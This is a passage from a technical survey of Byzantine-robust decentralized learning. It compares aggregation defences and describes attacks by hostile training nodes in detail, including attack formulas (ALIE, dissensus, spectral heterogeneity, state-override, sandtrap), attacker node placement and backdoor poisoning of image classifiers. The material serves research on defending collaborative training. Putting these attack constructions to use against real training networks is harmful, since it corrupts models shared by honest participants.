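None of the methods has a guarantee for the ring with even one hostile neighbour, but the size of the differences between their conditions still shows what each proof depends on. The original condition for ClippedGossip is eight times stricter than that for CS+ in the dense network and 84 times stricter in the ring, because it includes the additional factor γ. The condition for iterative outlier scissor gets stricter as the number of honest nodes grows. In a fully connected network with 10,000 honest nodes, it allows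 12 hostile ones, while the condition for CS+ allows 2,499.

The proofs require these conditions, but the methods may tolerate more hostile neighbours in practice. Gaucher and colleagues tested this on the network described earlier, with two groups of 13 honest nodes and eight links from each node to the other group. Its μ₂ is 16, so the general limit requires fewer than eight hostile neighbours per node. CS+ has a guarantee for up to three, and trimming by length has one for a single hostile neighbour. In one set of tests, the nodes only averaged vectors, and the two groups' vectors started far apart. Gaucher and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the theory ranks the methods correctly, and that trimming by length fails before the number of hostile neighbours reaches the general limit.

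### Adding links

New links help most where they connect distant parts of the network. The three-group proof gives a rule for two tight groups of honest nodes. If each node has k links to the other group, μ₂ is 2k. The general limit then requires each node to have more honest links to the other group than hostile neighbours, and CS+ requires more than twice as many such links as hostile neighbours. Links within a group do not count towards either requirement, because the bottleneck lies between the groups.

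In the ring of ten, linking each node to its two nearest neighbours on either side raises μ₂ from 0.38 to 1.76, which is still too low to tolerate one hostile neighbour per node. Linking each node to its three nearest on either side raises μ₂ to 4.38. The general limit would then allow two hostile neighbours per node, and CS+ is guaranteed to tolerate one.

Nearby links become much less useful as the ring grows. With 100 honest nodes, linking each node to its five nearest neighbours on each side gives a μ₂ of only 0.22. If each node instead has ten random neighbours, the number of links is the same but μ₂ is typically around 4. One hostile neighbour per node is then well within the general limit and close to what CS+ can guarantee.

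If 10% of a large network is hostile, a node with ten random neighbours has one hostile neighbour on average, but about one node in 80 has four or more. Since b is the largest hostile weight at any honest node, these nodes determine whether the guarantee holds. As nodes get more links, the differences between them matter less, the network behaves more like a fully connected one, and the limit on the hostile share again approaches one third.

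### New random peers in every round

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, published in October 2025, presents RPEL, a method without fixed neighbours. In every round, each honest node fetches the models of s randomly chosen nodes and combines them with its own using a robust rule. In the tests, the node first replaced each model with the average of the models closest to it, then applied the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

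Because nodes request models instead of receiving whatever others send, a hostile node can send its model to an honest node only when that node happens to pick it. If senders chose their recipients, hostile nodes could flood every honest node in every round. Every node is equally likely to be picked, so a good position in the network gives hostile nodes no advantage, and their share of the whole network is again the right measure. An attacker who can register many fake nodes therefore gains influence directly.

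The number of hostile nodes in a sample varies, so a node needs an upper limit that holds even for the unluckiest sample. Let b̂ be a number that, with high probability, no honest node's sample exceeds in any round. The paper calls b̂/(s + 1) the effective adversarial fraction. The one is there because the node also counts its own model. This fraction can be much higher than the share of hostile nodes:

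| Nodes | Hostile nodes | Models requested | Worst case b̂ | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 15 | 7 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 6 (20%) | 15 | 6 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 3 (15%) | 6 | 3 | 0.43 |

In the network of 100, one more hostile node would push the fraction above one half, where robust rules fail. With ten hostile nodes, RPEL reached very high accuracy on MNIST under three attacks, including ALIE. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network of 20 reached nearly 75% accuracy, about the same as when every node requested the models of all 19 others.

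If the hostile share stays the same, the sample size s provably needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10,000 of them hostile, samples of 30 gave every honest node an honest majority in all 200 rounds. This is not a firm guarantee, because the simulation was repeated only five times and the probability that at least one of the 90,000 honest nodes draws a hostile majority at some point in the 200 rounds is about 6%. With a fixed network and an attacker who can choose positions, each node would need at least 20,001 neighbours to be sure of an honest majority.

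An honest majority is also not enough for the convergence proof. The proof requires

κ + 1/ĥ < 1/6,

where ĥ = s + 1 − b̂ is the smallest number of honest models in any sample, and κ is the rule's largest squared error relative to the spread of the honest models. No rule can have a κ below b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂). For the network of 100 this is 7/2, or 21 times the permitted total. The good results in the table's three settings therefore come from tests alone.

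*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* also compares RPEL with CS+, trimming by length and ClippedGossip with its adaptive threshold. The other three methods used fixed random networks with the same number of model exchanges as RPEL. RPEL was more accurate on MNIST, especially when each node had few neighbours, and its worst honest node was consistently more accurate. The hostile nodes had random positions in the fixed networks. If an attacker can choose the positions, the other methods need b to equal the total number of hostile nodes, so they clip or discard far more honest information.

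RPEL requires that every node can reach every other. Sensors that communicate only over short distances, for example, cannot freely pick new neighbours, so the layout of their network still limits how many hostile neighbours it can tolerate.

### Which nodes are hostile

In a fixed network, the position of hostile nodes affects both sides of the limit. Suppose two of the twelve nodes in a ring are hostile. If they are next to each other, the ten honest nodes still form a connected line. If they are on opposite sides, the honest nodes split into two lines of five, μ₂ falls to zero, and no method can train on all the honest data.

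Researchers have placed hostile nodes in different ways. Those testing ClippedGossip attached extra hostile nodes to a finished honest network, while others chose existing nodes at random or fixed them in advance. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, September 2026) treats the position as a decision the attacker makes before training. It assumes that the network's links do not change and that the attacker knows the whole network.

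Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI) measures how strongly a set of hostile nodes can influence the honest ones over T rounds of plain averaging. For each honest node, BPI adds up the weight that reaches it from the hostile nodes in one step, two steps, and so on up to T steps, then averages these sums over all honest nodes. The one-step part is the hostile weight δ, and the other parts add the influence that travels through other nodes.

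In the three-node line A–B–C, a hostile node at C has a weight of 1/3 on B after one step and 1/3 after two, for a total of 2/3. It reaches A only after two steps, with a weight of 1/9. Averaging the totals for A and B gives C a BPI of about 0.39. A hostile node at B has a weight of 1/3 on both A and C at each of the two steps, so its BPI is about 0.67.

Checking every possible set of hostile nodes would take too long in a large network. The researchers therefore add one node at a time, always the one that increases BPI most, and then swap single nodes until no swap raises BPI further. This search requires no training runs and no knowledge of the honest nodes' data.

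The main tests compared six types of network, each with 50 nodes, five of them hostile. The nodes held similar shares of MNIST, had between four and five neighbours on average, and used plain averaging with Metropolis weights. Each test ran for 30 rounds and was repeated with five random seeds.

The researchers used two attacks. In the first, all hostile nodes added the same fixed vector to their models in every round, which lowered the accuracy of the honest nodes. In the second, each hostile node planted a backdoor by adding a small white square to a fifth of its training images and labelling those images as 0. The researchers measured how often honest nodes classified other digits with the square as 0. The table compares random positions with those chosen by BPI and single exchanges.

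| Network | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, chosen | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of five, joined in a ring | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Ten groups of five, each linked to four others | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Five loosely linked communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
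| Dense core of 10, sparse periphery of 40 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

The position of the hostile nodes matters most in networks where a few nodes have far more influence than the rest, and little in the first two networks, where all nodes have similar roles. In the network with a dense core, moving the same number of hostile nodes to better positions raised the backdoor's success rate from 17% to 61%.

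Simpler ways of placing hostile nodes worked well only on some networks. Picking the nodes with the most links lowered the honest nodes' accuracy by 19.6 points in the network with hubs, almost as much as BPI's choices did. In the network with links only between nearby nodes, it lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, about the same as random placement. Spreading the hostile nodes far apart worked well in that network and in the two networks made of groups of five, but poorly in the others. For the backdoor, this method slightly beat BPI in one network, with a success rate of 46.0%.

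We can infer little from the accuracy losses about networks that clip. The hostile nodes added a vector that was 64 times as long as the attacker's model when the attack began, and even a loose clipping threshold would have shortened it drastically. The backdoor is a more realistic test because the hostile nodes trained normally on partly manipulated data.

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested one robust rule, BALANCE, which accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. The permitted distance starts at 1.5 times the length of the node's own model and falls to about 0.9 times that length by the end of training. The node then gives the average of the accepted models a weight of 75%. The test used 20 nodes, four of them hostile, and compared the positions from the original evaluation of BALANCE with those chosen by BPI.

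The new positions raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a network with random links and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring. BALANCE sometimes let the backdoor spread further than plain averaging did, possibly because it rejected honest models while accepting hostile ones. With a weaker version of the fixed-vector attack, the new positions also caused a loss of accuracy that grew over 300 rounds, while the original positions did little damage.

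The study did not test trimming or clipping, so it does not show how much an attacker who chooses positions well would weaken these defences. BALANCE and own-model clipping both compare each neighbour's model with the node's own. BALANCE gives every model it accepts full influence, even one near the maximum permitted distance, whereas own-model clipping limits the influence of the models it accepts.

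## When honest nodes hold different data

The trimmed mean and clipping both limit a neighbour's influence based on how far its model lies from the others, regardless of why it is far away. They therefore treat an honest node with unusual data the same way as an attacker.

Suppose the node that holds 1.0 has four honest neighbours with 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.0, and the neighbour with 3.0 trained on data that no other node has. The average of all five values is 1.36. With b = 1, the trimmed mean discards 0.8 and 3.0 and returns 1.0. Clipping with a threshold of 0.3 and equal weights gives 1.02. Neither result would change if the 3.0 came from an attacker.

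### Measuring the difference

The heterogeneity ζ² is the average squared distance between the nodes' gradients and their mean. For example, two nodes might train a model with a single parameter x. Node A's error is ½x², which is lowest at x = 0, and node B's error is ½(x − 4)², which is lowest at x = 4. Their gradients are x and x − 4, with a mean of x − 2. Each gradient differs from the mean by 2 at every x, so ζ² is 4. If both errors were lowest at the same x, ζ² would be 0.

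Larger batches do not reduce ζ², because the gradients of A and B differ even if each node computes its gradient on all its data.

### A limit that applies even with a server

A server cannot distinguish a strange update sent by an attacker from one sent by an honest participant with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, used this to prove that no training method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of δζ², however many rounds it runs.

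An example shows where the product comes from. Ten participants each have an error of the form ½(x − a)², and at most one is hostile. Nine report a = 0 and one reports a = 10.

- If all ten are honest, the best common value is 1, and ζ² is (9 · 1² + 9²)/10 = 9.
- If the tenth is hostile, the best value for the others is 0.

As in the earlier example with four nodes, the server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The gradient equals the distance from the best value, so the squared gradient in that case is at least 0.25. With δ = 0.1, δζ² is 0.9, so this unavoidable error of 0.25 is a little over a quarter of δζ². If the odd participant reports 20 instead of 10, both ζ² and the unavoidable error become four times as large.

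In a network, the guarantee for ClippedGossip has the same form with an additional factor of 1/γ².

Karimireddy and colleagues also found a way around the limit. It disappears if the differences between honest gradients shrink along with the average gradient, so that

average of ‖∇fⱼ − ∇f‖² ≤ B² ‖∇f‖²,

where fⱼ is the error at honest node j, f is the average honest error, and B² is below a limit inversely proportional to δ. At the best common model, the average gradient is zero, so every honest node's gradient must be zero too. Nodes A and B cannot meet this condition, because x cannot be both 0 and 4. A large neural network may have enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. The honest gradients then agree more and more closely during training, and hostile ones become easier to recognise. To benefit from this, a rule has to become stricter as the honest nodes converge, which a fixed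 clipping threshold does not do.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) avoids the limit by assuming, in one step of its proof, that all honest nodes have the same data distribution.

### Failures without any attacker

Robust rules can fail on varied data even when every participant is honest. Suppose six participants hold −1 and five hold 1. The mean is about −0.09, but the median is −1, which ignores almost half of the participants. A trimmed mean gives −0.14 if it discards two values at each end, −0.33 if it discards four, and −1 if it discards five, which leaves only the median.

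Karimireddy and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST digits with a server and 20 honest participants. Each digit was rarer than the one before, and the participants held different data. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits. Centered clipping matched plain averaging.

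In a sparse network, the same problem can cut off whole groups of nodes. He and colleagues used the network mentioned earlier, a "dumbbell" in which a single link joins two tight groups of ten nodes. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. There were no attackers, and each group could learn the other's digits only through the link.

The trimmed mean, the geometric median and UBAR (a filter that tests received models on local data) all stayed near 50% accuracy, which a group can reach by learning only its own five digits. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain averaging. When both groups held all ten digits, the first three rules also did well, because neither group needed the link to the other.

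As in the earlier test with two groups, models from the other side looked like outliers. They were also outnumbered, since the node at each end of the link received nine models from its own group and one from the other. If the nodes had known there were no attackers, they could have trimmed nothing and avoided the loss. The test therefore shows the loss caused by trimming as a precaution.

In a second test, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the trimmed mean and the geometric median let the groups settle on different solutions even though all nodes had the same data distribution. The same thing happened in the earlier test with attackers near the link. The average model within each group was more than 80% accurate, but the average of all twenty models was less than 30% accurate. With ClippedGossip, the overall average was at least as good as the group averages, whether or not the data differed. Each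 result in these two tests comes from a single run.

### Why clipping lets some information through

Suppose every node in one group of the dumbbell holds 0, every node in the other holds 10, and no node takes gradient steps. With b = 1, trimming keeps the groups at 0 and 10 forever, as it kept the two triangles apart in the earlier example.

With Metropolis weights, the link has a weight of 1/11. If the nodes instead clip with a threshold of 1, the node at each end moves 1/11 towards the other group in the first round, and its own group then spreads the change. The difference between the two group averages falls by 1/55 per round, so it takes about 500 rounds to shrink from 10 to 1, compared with about 150 for plain averaging. Clipping delays the information from the other group, mostly while the groups are far apart, and has no further effect once the difference across the link is below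 the threshold.

During training, each group's gradients also pull its models away from the other group's. Clipping can bring the groups together only if the threshold is high enough for the link to counteract this pull.

CS+ ignores the other group in this situation because a hostile node at the far end of the link could move this group in the same way and just as fast.

### Adding a link or averaging in random groups

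He and colleagues added one random link between the two groups, which raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286. ClippedGossip and plain averaging converged faster, but the other three rules remained stuck at 50%. A second link usually joins two different nodes, since only 18 of the 99 remaining pairs include an end of the first link. Each linked node then still receives only one model from the other group, which it can reject as before.

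Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the vectors it receives into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging in groups of s reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s. However, one hostile vector contaminates its whole group's average, so the hostile share can become up to s times as large. If two of 20 vectors are hostile, dividing the 20 into pairs gives ten averages, of which two may be contaminated.

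In the test with rare digits, bucketing with pairs raised the accuracy of the median from 80.4% to 95.6% and that of the geometric median from 82.6% to 97.3%. It also helped against the mimic attack, in which all hostile participants copy the messages of one honest participant and so give that participant's data too much weight. No filter can identify these messages as hostile, because they are identical to an honest participant's. With five hostile participants out of 25, bucketing raised the accuracy of the geometric median from 78.9% to 91.2%, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging.

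The dumbbell is a harder case for bucketing because each end of the link receives only one outside model. Averaging this model with a local one halves its distance from the others, but the result is usually still the most distant. Bucketing raised the trimmed mean above 50%, though not to ClippedGossip's level. It raised the geometric median by only one percentage point and barely changed UBAR's result. With both bucketing and the extra link, every rule exceeded 50%.

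### Mixing each input with its nearest neighbours

The guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random groupings. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that involves no randomness. If f of n vectors may be hostile, the server replaces every vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself. It then applies a robust rule to these averages.

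In the example with six participants at −1 and five at 1, if f is 2, each −1 becomes the average of six −1s and three 1s, which is −0.33. Each 1 becomes the average of five 1s and four −1s, which is 0.11. The median is now −0.33 instead of −1, which is much closer to the original mean of −0.09.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's error coefficient κ, its largest squared error relative to the spread of the honest vectors, to at most

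8f(κ + 1) / (n − f).

If κ is bounded, this gives the best possible order of error, δζ². The proof requires a server, a known f and an honest majority.

They tested the methods on MNIST with 17 participants, four of them hostile, who held very different data. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%. The table gives the trimmed mean's best accuracy during training, with and without the two remedies, averaged over five runs.

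| Attack | Trimmed mean alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 76.2% | 55.9% | 79.0% |
| Inner product manipulation | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.9% |
| False labels | 36.9% | 70.2% | 94.8% |
| Reversed signs | 27.5% | 51.0% | 84.8% |
| Mimic | 89.8% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

Bucketing made the trimmed mean worse under the first two attacks. With two vectors per bucket, 17 vectors form nine buckets, and the four hostile vectors can contaminate four of them. A trimmed mean that discards four values at each end then keeps only the median.

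Mixing improved the result under every attack and raised the worst result from 27.5% to 79.0%. The theory does not explain this, because the trimmed mean already has the best order of error without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain it.

A node can also use mixing, as RPEL does with its random samples, but this would not help at the bottleneck of the dumbbell. The node at the end of the link has ten models with the value 0, including its own, and one from across the link with the value 10. With f = 1, the ten zeros mix only with each other and stay at 0. The model from across the link mixes with nine zeros and becomes 1, which the trimmed mean then discards.

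### Testing models on local data

With UBAR, which *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced, each node tests its neighbours' models in two stages and uses its own data in the second:

1. The node selects a set fraction of its neighbours, choosing those whose models are closest to its own.
2. It measures the error of each selected model on a random sample of its own data and keeps those that do at least as well as its own model. If none do, it keeps the best one.

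The node averages the models it has kept, combines the result with its own model and takes a gradient step. According to *Basil* (2021), the node reuses the training sample for the test, so it need not set data aside. Computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours and the size of the model, as with BRIDGE.

The second stage can catch a harmful model that lies close to the node's own, which a distance test would miss. But it assumes that a model that is good for the network also does well on the node's own data. In the dumbbell, a model trained on the digits 5 to 9 does badly on images of 0 to 4, so the nodes holding 0 to 4 reject it, even though they need it most. He and colleagues conclude that the method works only when all nodes have the same data distribution.

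*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) introduced BALANCE, in which each node judges other nodes' models only by their distance from its own. The distance limit shrinks during training, which suits honest models that move closer together. But if different data keep two honest models far apart, their nodes may eventually stop accepting each other's models.

### Do robustness and learning conflict?

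Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that such failures are unavoidable because a node that knows enough to recognise every harmful model has little left to learn from its neighbours. They make this argument separately for the two kinds of test.

Suppose a node using a distance test could choose a reference model and a threshold that accept every good model and reject every bad one. The node could then find a good model by itself by searching for any model within the threshold. The search might take an impractical amount of computation, but it would need no information from the neighbours. A node that still needs its neighbours therefore cannot have a perfect test, and an attacker can send a harmful model that lies within its threshold.

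A node can judge other models accurately by testing them on its local data only if those data represent the whole task well. A node with such data can also train a good model alone, so the test fails for the nodes that have much to learn from others.

To test the second argument, Raynal and Troncoso trained ten honest participants on MNIST and had one of them judge the others' updates. This participant held a tenth of the training data, with all digits evenly represented. One rule they tested, much like the second stage of UBAR, rejected any model with a higher error than the participant's own. It accepted 31.5% of the updates that were harmful when judged on the full data set.

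They also tested own-model clipping in a fully linked network of 20 nodes, two of them hostile. The hostile nodes tried to cancel out the honest contributions and pull every model towards zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack made little progress in 50 epochs, but even without an attack the honest nodes learned nothing in that time. With a threshold of 5, the honest nodes learned quickly without an attack, but under attack the hostile nodes took almost complete control within 50 epochs.

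The strongest reply is that a node can limit the effect of hostile models without recognising them. Raynal and Troncoso's first theorem applies only to a perfect test, and the convergence proofs for clipping do not assume one. They compare the total harm of communication with its total benefit. Gaucher and colleagues proved a bound for CS+, for example. In a fully linked network of 18 honest and two hostile nodes, with the largest permitted step size, it guarantees that one round reduces the honest nodes' average squared distance from their starting average to at most 44% of its previous value, even though none of them has identified an attacker.

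Honest gradients pull the model back, which limits how far small manipulations can add up. Raynal and Troncoso overlook this when they also argue that an attacker with a limit of τ per round can move a model by τ times the number of rounds. Suppose the error is ½(x − a)², the step size is s, and the hostile neighbours push the model away from a by at most δτ per round. The push and the pull balance when the model is δτ/s away from a, which is 0.3 for δ = 0.1, τ = 0.3 and s = 0.1. If the threshold τ stays fixed, smaller steps therefore let the attacker move the model further.

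Nodes can gain from cooperation despite the remaining error. If nodes A and B from the first example train alone, they end at 0 and 4. The squared gradient of their average error is 4 at both points, which equals ζ². With cooperation, the bound is of order δζ²/γ², which is much smaller than ζ² if the hostile weight is low and the network is well connected.

This reply does not fully answer the experimental results. Hostile nodes held 10% of the weight in the clipping test, far above the limit in the ClippedGossip proof, and the runs used fixed thresholds. The guarantee for CS+ covers two hostile nodes among 20, but Raynal and Troncoso did not test that rule.

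A small average error can also hide a serious failure. In another of Raynal and Troncoso's tests, ten participants, two of them hostile, trained a model to predict diabetes. Under attack, own-model clipping and two server rules all had an error rate of 32%, the same as the best result in the study that proposed the application. But the attacked models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and the error rate looked acceptable only because most people in the test data did not have the disease. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some applications, such as advertising, may be able to tolerate the remaining risk, but they do not think medicine can.

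## Attacks designed for exchange between neighbours

A hostile node in a network receives its neighbours' individual models, so it can work out what each neighbour is about to average and tailor a separate message to each one. Researchers first adapted two attacks from the server setting, then designed new ones for networks.

### Two attacks carried over from servers

In ALIE, the attackers send the honest mean minus z standard deviations for each parameter. The node in the earlier examples holds 1.0, and its honest neighbours hold 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. These five values have a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so with z = 1 the hostile neighbour sends 0.85. The trimmed mean with b = 1 discards 0.8 and 1.3, keeps 0.85 and returns 0.96. Clipping with a threshold of 0.3 leaves 0.85 unchanged, and the node moves to 0.99 instead of 1.02. Both rules limit values based on their distance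 from other values, and 0.85 is less extreme than the honest 0.8. The attackers can repeat this small error in the same direction every round.

The usual formula chooses z so that some honest models lie even further from the mean than the hostile ones. With n participants, f of them hostile, it takes the number of honest participants that the attackers need for a majority,

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

and sets z to the point where the standard normal distribution function equals (n − f − s)/(n − f). He and colleagues give this formula for their own tests. If n and f count the whole network, z is 0 for their small-world network of 12 nodes and about 0.14 for their torus of 11. With z = 0, the attackers send the exact honest average, so these tests are weak evidence that any rule resists ALIE.

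IPM, the reversed-average attack, works against a server when honest gradients differ a lot and their mean is close to zero, as often happens late in training. Suppose five honest gradients for one parameter are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers each send −0.1, the reversed mean. The median of all seven values is −0.1, and a trimmed mean that discards the two lowest and two highest values gives about −0.03. Both have the wrong sign, so the server moves the parameter in the direction that increases the error.

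Neither attack transfers directly to a network. The honest average of the whole network may be far from the models in one neighbourhood, where a message close to that average would stand out. He and colleagues therefore calculate the mean and standard deviation for ALIE from the target's own neighbourhood. Gaucher and colleagues start from the target's model xᵢ and send

xᵢ + ζᵢ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the direction of the attack and ζᵢ its strength. For ALIE, aᵢ is the vector of standard deviations.

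Reversing a gradient makes the model worse at its task, but when nodes exchange models, reversing a model pulls the parameters towards zero. Gaucher and colleagues use this reversal as their version of IPM, setting aᵢ to minus the average honest model. A further attack, devised by He and colleagues, instead reverses the weighted sum of differences that moves a node towards its neighbours. They chose this sum because it plays the same role in gossip averaging as the average gradient does at a server.

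### Cancelling the progress of averaging

The new attack is called dissensus. Each hostile neighbour of node i sends

xᵢ − (ε/δᵢ) Σₖ Wᵢₖ (xₖ − xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the honest neighbours, δᵢ is the hostile weight at node i, and ε sets the strength. Under plain averaging, the node then moves only 1 − ε times as far as its honest neighbours alone would move it. With ε = 1 it stays where it is, and with a larger ε it moves away from them. The earlier tests in which hostile nodes cancelled 5% of the honest pull, or more than all of it, used dissensus with ε set to 0.05 and 1.5.

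In the example, the honest differences add up to 0.1, so a hostile neighbour with the same weight as the others needs to send only 0.9. One of the honest neighbours holds this value, so no rule based on distance can treat the two differently. An older attack by Peng and Ling makes the neighbours' models add up to zero. Here the hostile neighbour would have to send −4.1, which is much easier to filter out.

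Clipping resists dissensus when the honest neighbours agree with each other. If all four were 0.3 above the node, the hostile neighbour would have to send a difference of −1.2 to cancel theirs, and a threshold of 0.3 would cut this to −0.3. Clipping fails at a bottleneck, where only one neighbour links the node to another group. Suppose that neighbour is 1 above the node and the other three honest neighbours agree with the node. The hostile neighbour sends a difference of −1, and the two differences cancel at any threshold because clipping leaves them equal in size.

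He and colleagues write that plain averaging reaches the correct consensus under the dissensus attack if the network is fully connected. However, their proof shows only that the attack leaves the average of the honest models unchanged. With ε = 1, every honest node in such a network keeps its own model, so the nodes do not agree. The attack has no counterpart when an honest server does the averaging, because the server sends every node the same model.

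### Pushing the network apart along its weakest division

Gaucher and colleagues derive the dissensus attack by finding the small push that most increases the differences between honest neighbours after one round. When they maximise the differences after many rounds instead, they get a different attack, called spectral heterogeneity.

Ordinary averaging shrinks some patterns of disagreement faster than others. With a communication step size η, each round multiplies a pattern by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian. The slowest pattern to shrink belongs to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which is the algebraic connectivity μ₂. This pattern, called the Fiedler vector, gives each node a number, and the signs of these numbers typically divide the network into two parts with few links between them. If eᵢ is the number for node i, the attack pushes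 the node in the direction

aᵢ = eᵢ Σₖ eₖ xₖ.

In a network of two equal groups where every node has the same number of links to the other group, aᵢ is half the difference between the two group averages and points away from the other group at every node.

Suppose a single link joins a group of nodes that all hold 0 to a group that all hold 10. Dissensus can affect only the two nodes at the ends of the link, because every other node agrees with its honest neighbours, leaving no difference to cancel. The spectral attack targets all the nodes. Under a robust rule it has no effect where honest neighbours agree exactly, but such exact agreement is rare in training.

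In the February 2025 version of their MNIST comparison, Gaucher and colleagues tested CS+, trimming by length and ClippedGossip with its adaptive threshold against ALIE, reversed averages, dissensus and spectral heterogeneity. They used the earlier network, with two groups of 13 honest nodes, and trained for 300 steps with five random seeds per test. Spectral heterogeneity broke trimming by length and ClippedGossip with fewer hostile neighbours than dissensus or ALIE needed. The nodes held fairly similar data, and the researchers conclude that robustness was limited mainly by the network's connectivity, which spectral heterogeneity exploits.

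A single-run test on CIFAR-10 photographs used five hostile neighbours per node. This is below the general limit of eight for this network, but more than any of the proofs covers. Trimming by length failed under the spectral heterogeneity attack, and both clipping rules failed under the reversed averages attack. These results don't contradict any theorem, but they show that CS+ can fail well below the number of hostile neighbours at which every method loses its guarantee.

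The two successful attacks also do different damage. Reversed averages push all the nodes in the same direction and move their common average. Spectral heterogeneity pushes the two groups apart, which leaves the average unchanged if the pushes are equally strong.

### Attackers that know only their own models

These attacks assume that the hostile nodes know the honest models, but the attack in *DMPA* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only the hostile nodes' own models. The hostile nodes train normally and then find the main pattern in how their models vary together. They reverse the sign of each model, add a correction along this pattern, and average the results. For the 10% of parameters with the largest values, they use the individual reversed values instead of the average.

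The researchers tested the attack on ten nodes, four of them hostile, in a fully connected network, a ring and a star. All nodes had similar data and trained for ten rounds. The table gives the honest nodes' F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, when they used the trimmed mean. The figure in brackets is the score under the most damaging of three older attacks, including ALIE.

| Data | Fully connected | Ring | Star |
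|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.73) | 0.81 (0.82) |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.86 (0.89) | 0.77 (0.80) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 (0.65) | 0.31 (0.26) | 0.19 (0.60) |

Feng and colleagues also tested plain averaging, the median and Krum, a rule that selects the model closest to its nearest neighbours. In their figures, DMPA produced the lowest score in only 26 of the 36 combinations of data, network and rule, although they write that it did so in every case. With Krum in a fully connected network, for example, DMPA reduced the MNIST score to 0.01, but on CIFAR-10 the score was 0.57 under DMPA and 0.23 under ALIE.

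Scores on CIFAR-10 collapsed in the fully connected network, but 40% of the nodes were hostile, and no method has a guarantee when more than a third are. The trimmed mean scored the same there as plain averaging, so it gave no protection. Feng and colleagues do not state how many values the nodes discarded, and discarding too few may be part of the reason. On the ring, discarding one value at each end leaves only the median, so the trimmed mean and the median had identical scores on MNIST. The study did not test any form of clipping.

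### Overriding a model or isolating a node

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, present two attacks that a single hostile node can carry out. One is the state-override attack mentioned earlier, in which the hostile node h sends node i

(target − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ) / Wᵢₕ,

where the target is the model that node i is meant to adopt, and the sum covers node i's own model and those of its honest neighbours. In the example, with all weights equal to 1/6 and a target of 0, the hostile neighbour sends −5.1. The six values then add up to zero, and so does their plain average.

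Clipping with a threshold of 0.3 reduces the hostile node's pull to 0.05 in one round, but the node can repeat the attack. It also attacks its other neighbours, and once their models have moved, they pull their own neighbours in the same direction. Eventually, only the honest nodes' gradients counteract the shift.

The sandtrap attack excludes one victim from training. It uses the same formula with the victim's own model as the target, so the victim learns nothing from its neighbours. With one hostile neighbour, the message sent to the victim is the dissensus message with ε = 1. The hostile node sends its other neighbours a combination of honest models that leaves out the victim's.

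Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks on ClippedGossip with eight honest nodes and one hostile node. They divided the MNIST digits among the nodes by class, so a node training alone could learn only about one digit. One network was a torus in which every node had four neighbours. The other was a dumbbell, with two groups of four honest nodes joined by a single link and the hostile node attached to both ends of it. The table shows accuracy after 300 epochs, with either the ideal threshold or a fixed threshold of 1.

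| | Torus, ideal | Torus, fixed | Dumbbell, ideal | Dumbbell, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9% | 87.0% | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| State-override, all honest nodes | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Sandtrap, victim | 15.4% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, other honest nodes | 62.1% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 35.3% |

In the state-override tests, the attack's target was a model with every parameter set to zero, which performs no better than chance. All honest nodes reached it within 150 epochs. The earlier estimate of how far a steady push can move a model, δτ/s, helps explain why the fixed threshold failed. With a hostile weight of 0.25, a threshold of 1 and the step size of 0.01 used in these tests, the estimate is 25, while models in one of the tests began only about 9 away from zero. The estimate assumes a much simpler error function than a neural network's, but it shows how weak the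 honest gradients are when steps are small.

The ideal threshold made the attack faster. This threshold depends on the distances between honest models, and the attack increases those distances by moving some nodes before others. Early in training, the threshold was up to a thousand times higher under attack than without one, which let the hostile node move its neighbours much further in each round.

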